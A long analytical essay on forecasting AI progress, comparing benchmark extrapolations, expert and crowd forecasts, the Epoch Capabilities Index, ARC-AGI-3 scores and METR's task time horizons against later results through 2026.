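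A trend is least useful when every system scores near zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that a straight line from such scores can put success decades or centuries away, although benchmark scores have repeatedly not risen in straight lines. For tasks AI cannot yet do, he would rather reason from the resources the human brain needs. He assumes that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's could take anywhere from the computation spent on AI so far to 10⁴⁵ operations, with every power of ten equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is about 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. This method avoids extrapolating scores, but its answer depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

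### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best scores AI would have achieved on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and classify images that someone had altered to fool it. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

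| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | 1.94 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | 0.44 too low |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | 0.12 too low |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | 0.18 too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% probability. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain the smaller miss, on MMLU. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result without that limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

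The prizes were also small, averaging about $20 per participant for each question. But Steinhardt had paid around $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, who could enter any range. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

Nearly all of the MATH error came from one system, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The contest is therefore weak evidence about whether forecasters were generally too low on MATH that year, but they did underestimate how far a single paper could raise the score.

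### Forecasts from 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that the MATH score had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark. Extrapolation would have done much worse on MATH. A log-odds line through the scores of August 2021 and June 2022 gives about 95% for June 2023, and a straight line gives nearly 100%, because both extend the pace of Minerva's jump.

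He had instead listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated what each would add. Most contributed, although he forgot that developers also train larger models on more data. The contest's rules also affected the result. Another method in the record-setting paper scored about ten points higher, but it did not count because its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by using a program to run calculations, which the rules also excluded.

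Steinhardt ranked himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus about level, followed by the AI experts and superforecasters in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and then Hypermind. He was grading his own forecasts on two benchmarks, but he had published his reasons in advance. Hypermind's forecasters repeated their mistake on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

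The Forecasting Research Institute has since graded that tournament. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY were well above what participants had expected, and that superforecasters were especially far off. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% by 2024. Steinhardt notes that they had not taken Minerva into account, possibly because they ran out of time.

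Experts have made similar errors more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel to predict scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, years earlier than the median expert predicted. This guarantees that the forecast's final result will be at least 33%, although later scores could be lower because the benchmark's questions change over time.

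A group of 421 people who follow AI closely did better over a single year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The organisers added scores from OpenAI's new model o3 to the survey several weeks after it opened, so some people had answered without seeing them.

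| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software problems | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were not consistently too low or too high. Some who were too low on Cybench had not extrapolated earlier scores and said only that the benchmark looked hard. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and expected them to level off near 90%.

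The ceiling may have been lower than that. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, which would put the ceiling near 84% for a model that hadn't seen the problems in training. Leading models could score higher, since OpenAI also found that they had seen some of them.

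A fifth benchmark in the survey, RE-Bench, scores machine-learning work against a human baseline of 1 rather than as a percentage. The forecast of 1.1 was close to the result of 1.13. Some participants predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores the organisers thought possible on each task. These participants had apparently extended the trend without checking for a ceiling.

### Whether exponential growth misled the forecasters

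People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to extend the growth by intuition. Most estimates were far too low. The same tendency would cause large errors in benchmark forecasts, because a logistic curve looks exponential while scores are low. In the example that began at 5%, someone who extrapolated the scores linearly would predict 35% for the fifth year, while the log-odds line gives 82%.

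The MATH forecasters predicted close to exponential growth rather than linear growth. Starting from 6.9% in August 2021, they predicted 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the next four Junes, a doubling time of about 16 months. Continuing the first year's gain in a straight line would have given only about 32% for 2025. In log-odds, their forecasts rise by 0.5 to 0.9 each year, which is also close to a steady trend. Their curve was reasonable, but Minerva achieved nearly the whole predicted four-year rise in the first year.

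The forecasters also had no exponential series to misperceive, unlike the people in the experiments, because the earlier scores showed almost no growth. One commenter on Steinhardt's results recalled that the only scores available came from two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that GPT-2 had scored below 15% on nearly every topic and level of difficulty.

Revenue is a better test because the forecasters had a growth rate to work from. The survey of 421 people also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents explained that they had multiplied by two or three, so they were extrapolating exponentially. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2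 billion, so they used the right kind of curve but too low a growth rate.

The bias may still have affected people who gave no reasons. The Institute's expert panel, for example, predicted a rise of less than five points a year on LiveCodeBench Pro. But its forecast for 2026 was already too low, and misjudging how growth compounds can hardly cause a large error so soon. AI forecasts also don't all err in the same direction. Steinhardt's forecasters expected too much progress on altered images, and the 2025 group expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. Open Philanthropy's review of AI questions on Metaculus cites an analysis of 64 questions from 2021 that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon.

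### Many benchmarks on one scale

Even a good log-odds fit is useful only for a short time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The best systems then score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A forecaster who wants a longer trend has to connect an old benchmark to its harder successors.

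Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by estimating an ability C for every AI model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, both on the same scale:

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. The method resembles Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

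Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The data do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Since 2023, the ability of frontier models, those that were the best when released, has risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A single straight line fits the rise fairly well, but two lines fit better, with a slope of 0.352 units a year up to April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards.

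The evidence for that break is only suggestive. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of simulations that contained none. Kwa and colleagues independently found signs that the length of tasks AI could complete grew faster in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

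Ho and colleagues tested linear extrapolation by fitting a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low. They chose that date to make the test hard, because OpenAI was about to release o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model.

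The size of the underestimate depends on the fitting window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 in June 2024. Adding 0.352 units a year, the rate before the break, gives about 2.2 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. At the rate after the break, the gap equals nearly eight months of progress. That is a moderate error for a forecast made just before a major change in method, and it is small compared with the error on MATH in 2022.

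Epoch AI continuously updates the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of this scale with larger numbers. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, finds that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, and the slower rate from before April 2024 gives about 158. The actual figure was 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on OpenAI's latest model. The faster rate gave a figure only one point too low, but it was calculated partly from models released after GPT-5.

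A single number does not show how models differ in their strengths. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images. Developers might raise the index by training for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues found abilities 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose scores AI companies had reported than on other benchmarks. The difference, about a fifth of a year's progress, was not statistically significant.

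### Why ability rises in a straight line

The straight line is partly a result of how Ho and colleagues built the scale. They defined a unit of ability as a fixed change in log-odds on any given benchmark, so when ability rises steadily, scores follow logistic curves over time, as many forecasters would have assumed anyway. If they had reported e^C instead, the same models would show exponential growth of about 73% a year, and the rewritten formula would predict the same scores.

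They convert C to METR's time horizon, the task length that Kwa and colleagues tracked. For the models with both figures, the time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69 × C). An annual gain of 0.55 units in C therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months.

The fit uses no release dates, so the scale does not guarantee that ability rises in a straight line over time. Ability could have levelled off, and its rate of growth apparently did change in 2024. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic formula with one in which each score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% and then stops, and it fitted the data about equally well. A forecaster can reasonably extend the line without treating its straightness as a law of AI progress.

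The line also can't be used to predict when AI will master a new benchmark. When all models score near zero, their scores reveal little about the benchmark's difficulty or slope, and Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was among the hardest on their list. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at roughly its usual rate over that period, so the jump is more likely due to overestimated difficulty than to a general acceleration.

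### ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unfamiliar to the AI systems playing them. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games, while the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5% when the Foundation released them in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

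A forecaster in March had no trend to extend, and even the starting point was uncertain. The first version of the Foundation's paper reported a best score of 0.37%, and an April revision reported 0.5% for a different model. The difference is 0.13 percentage points, but in log-odds it is 0.3, as much as the difference between 50% and 57%.

By late July, two scores were available to extrapolate from. The last row of the table gives a range because the first score's exact date in March is unknown.

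| Curve through the March and July scores | Forecast for 3 September | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | About 40% | 62.7% |
| Exponential | 96% or more | 62.7% |
| Line in log-odds | 60 to 66% | 62.7% |

The log-odds line was by far the most accurate of the three, on a benchmark where the score rose through most of its range within six months. This could easily be luck, because the line was based on only two earlier results, from models by different companies. The forecast also covered just six weeks, and over a year the same method badly missed Minerva's jump.

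The result depends on the software that connects the model to the games, as the Atari records depended on how much data researchers allowed. The 62.7% comes from the Foundation's standard setup, which it uses to compare every company's models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory during play. In log-odds, those two scores are 6.4 apart, more than the 5.8 between the best score in March and 62.7%. Log-odds exaggerate differences near the ceiling, where going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 91% to 99%. But the gap is also 37 percentage points, so a forecast for ARC-AGI-3 that did not name the setup could have been almost exactly right or far too low, depending on which score it was compared with.

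## Task time horizons, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed rating each system by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no ceiling. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

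### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The researchers paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

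Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and software scores the results. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

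The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had horizons four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours would then complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, a little over a third of four-hour tasks and 12% of twenty-hour tasks.

Time horizons are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

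### The curves that METR compared

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This exponential trend accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms, whereas linear and hyperbolic trends fitted poorly.

They had only twelve leading models, so they did not fit more flexible curves. One candidate was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It includes the plain exponential as a special case, so its best fit is always at least as good, even if the true trend is a plain exponential. With so few models, a slightly better fit would have been weak evidence for the extra parameters.

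A close fit over six years also provides little evidence about whether the slope is about to change, and the forecast date depends more on the slope than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, horizons would reach one working month 4.8 years later. Halving o1's starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

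### The 2025 trend against the models of 2026

In April 2025 the leading model was OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows what a forecaster starting from o3 would have predicted for February 2026.

| Extrapolation from o3 | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 | 3.3 hours |
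| Exponential, doubling every 207 days (models since 2019) | 4.9 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 143 days (models of 2024) | 7.7 hours |
| Measured | About 12 hours |

The comparison is unfair to all three forecasts, because METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and some horizons rose as a result. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's rose less, from 4 hours 50 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The earlier Opus 4.5 figure is given in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein. If the new tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon by a similar proportion, its horizon on the old tasks would have been between about 8 and 11 hours.

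On that basis, the forecast from the 2024 models was slightly to moderately low, and the forecast from the whole record was too low by a factor of about two. Starting from o3 makes the whole-record forecast look more accurate, because o3 was above the fitted line. That line reached only about two and a half hours by February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster, more recent trend because it was based on only seven models.

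### When the horizon reaches a working month

The usual threshold in these forecasts is 167 hours, the working time in a month. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often start to produce economic value after about a month. A system with this horizon might pick up the background it needs for a job, as an employee does.

Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The doubling times in the table come from METR's January 2026 release. Both straight lines end at Opus 4.6. One starts at GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the other starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of an hour.

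| Data used | Growth | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, models since 2019 | Doubling every 197 days | February 2028 |
| Exponential, models since 2023 | Doubling every 131 days | June 2027 |
| Exponential, models since 2024 | Doubling every 89 days | January 2027 |
| Straight line from February 2025 | 11.6 hours a year | 2039 |
| Straight line from March 2023 | 4.1 hours a year | 2063 |

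The choice of window shifts the exponential forecast by 13 months and the linear forecast by 24 years. The linear fits are mainly useful as a contrast, because the yearly gain in hours has been growing quickly. The line fitted to the later window rises nearly three times as fast as the other.

These dates combine different versions of METR's data. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but the doubling times in the table predate the correction. Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which uses METR's results file, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. With those rates, the first date moves earlier, to January 2028, and the second moves about a week earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, which would give March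 2027. A 20% error in the starting horizon moves the date by one or two months.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A change of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would move the crossing date by three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

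Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Extending an AI system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

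Leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and late 2024, so the scale may account for part of the fast growth in those years, but it cannot account for the growth that followed. From o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 100 days, or every 120 days if the newer tasks inflated Opus 4.6's figure as much as they inflated GPT-5's.

### Growth faster than exponential

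The AI Futures Project's model allows superexponential growth, like the hyperbola from the invented test, in which every doubling took half as long as the last. A much milder version has nearly the same effect in the end. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes 10% less time. The total time for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months,

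which never exceeds 40 months however large n becomes. The horizon goes to infinity in June 2029. An exponential with a fixed doubling time of four months would then stand at about 12,000 hours, or six working years.

The two curves are hard to tell apart before then. After a year, the exponential curve gives a horizon of 96 hours and the superexponential curve gives 125. That difference of about 30% is smaller than the change in GPT-5's horizon when METR enlarged its set of tasks. The horizon reaches a working month in about 15 months on the exponential curve and 13 on the superexponential curve.

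One argument for superexponential growth follows from the definition of a time horizon. A system that could complete tasks of any length that people can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that if somebody builds one, the long-term trend must be faster than exponential, because the curve goes to infinity on the date the system appears. The argument is valid, but it does not give that date, and growth could still be exponential for years before a sudden jump at the end.

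Another argument is that later doublings should be easier because they may require fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a six-month project may need to learn little more to manage a twelve-month one, whereas going from one hour to two may require new abilities. Fithian's results show no such easing in the range that METR's tasks cover, because difficulty rises at a nearly steady rate above 30 minutes, but they cannot rule it out for tasks that take months.

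The argument with the most direct evidence is that AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. METR looked for this feedback in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

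METR measured those scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the usual relation between the scales holds, a rise 1.9 times as fast means a doubling time about half as long. A superexponential curve requires the doubling time to shrink, but a single drop could equally be a switch from one exponential to a steeper one. This kind of evidence would favor the AI Futures model only if the doubling time shrank repeatedly.

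The finding is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the comparison includes unreleased models.

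The record of the original *AI 2027* forecast is mixed. Its superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and called this strong evidence against the line. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, but METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about three doublings short of the forecast. However, thezvi considers METR's estimate of the speed-up in research several months ahead of the scenario's timetable.

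Small changes in the assumed acceleration change the date a lot. If each doubling in the example takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the curve goes to infinity in October 2032 instead of June 2029. With 15%, it does so in spring 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi makes the same point while disagreeing with the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update. He puts the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the Project's estimate.

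### S-curves through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so growth would already have begun to slow by the time they wrote.

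Their explanation is that progress came from two technologies, each with its own S-curve. The first is the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The second is the extra training that produces reasoning models. They combine them as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Because the parts multiply, reasoning can take over as the base levels off, and the product still looks roughly exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. A product of several S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as one part after another levels off, and stops growing after the last inflection point.

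In the fitted model, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Growth would continue only if developers found another technology as important as reasoning.

The S-curve's better fit is weak evidence for a plateau. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On the ordinary scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts as much as missing a 12-minute horizon completely, so a few recent models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every model on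 the same data used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

Later models contradict the single S-curve, whose ceiling was too low, as it is for most fitted S-curves. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here was in early June 2025. That summer, METR estimated horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at around 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that in November 2025 on the same set of tasks, and Opus 4.6 had more than three times that horizon.

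The two-part curve is harder to refute. It was not due to plateau until after July 2026, but its forecast for February was already too low. The curve ran close to METR's long-run exponential, which implied a time horizon of only a few hours by then. This error counts against the fitted numbers rather than the idea of several S-curves, because a supporter could raise the ceiling on reasoning or add a third technology to account for 2026. The hypothesis can be tested only if its supporters fix the number of components and their ceilings in advance.

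### Horizons above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To estimate a horizon of t hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that the system completes and some that it fails. The longest task in the original set took people 30 hours, and few others were close to that. With too few long tasks, the estimated 50% point depends on extending the fitted curve beyond most of the data. If β is 0.86, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes 64% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes 77%. Doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours therefore adds about one expected success on ten such tasks.

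Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to spend days on each one, and realistic projects often need a person to judge the result. Errors in the tasks also matter more when a system completes nearly every task.

The result for Mythos therefore could not settle which curve is right. Starting from 12 hours in February, the three doubling times give about 15, 17 and 19 hours for early April, and the Mythos result of "at least 16" hardly distinguishes between them. By 20 November 2026 the forecasts were much further apart, at 33 hours for the trend since 2019, 55 for the trend since 2023 and 113 for the trend since 2024. The steeper straight line gave 21 hours. All four were beyond the range METR considered reliable.

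METR published a new assessment that day, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, wrote in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

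That counts against a general plateau by the autumn of 2026, when the two-part S-curve was due to flatten. It is weaker evidence about whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates of how long people would need, and errors that grow with task length would change the shape of the trend. The old and new horizons are also hard to compare, as they were in January, when METR's change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half and Opus 4.5's by a tenth.

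### What a 12-hour horizon means in practice

Even a perfectly fitted trend would not show what a system at a given point on the chart can do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. On this view, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so it cannot show whether capability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

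A time horizon partly addresses this, because hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. But Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps for an AI system. A forecaster who only wants to predict when a trend will cross a threshold doesn't need equal steps, but does need the trend to continue on the chosen scale and the threshold to represent the ability in question. The second condition is more doubtful for METR's tasks.

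The people whose completion times set the task lengths knew little about the projects beforehand, and METR compares them with new employees or freelancers. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results matched the contractors' times. If maintainers' times set the task lengths, horizons on such work would be 5 to 18 times shorter. They would then reach a working month 7 to 12 months later if they double every 89 days, and 15 to 27 months later if they double every 197 days.

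METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer ones for 16 complications, such as changing conditions, limited resources and irreversible mistakes. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than eight. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each additional complication lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Success rates rose about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which suggests that messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement, at least over the limited range they could test.

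METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), acknowledged that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear. At the time, AI systems could not reliably handle even fairly simple computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. The open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update also suggest that the link is unclear. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

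In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside AI companies should now replace these extrapolations. He finds much shorter horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for a rough check. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table applies METR's formula to these figures, using the geometric mean of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

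| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation uses only four percentages, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. The models and the people judging success also differ from METR's. At a 50% success rate, though, growth is nearly as fast as in METR's data since 2023. The March horizon at that rate is about a fourteenth of the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 a month earlier. At 80%, growth is much slower, as Naam found.

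If these rates continued, OpenAI's agents would complete half of the company's month-long research tasks by about May 2029 and 80% by around 2041. METR's trend since 2023 implies that agents would reach the 50% level on METR's own tasks two years earlier.
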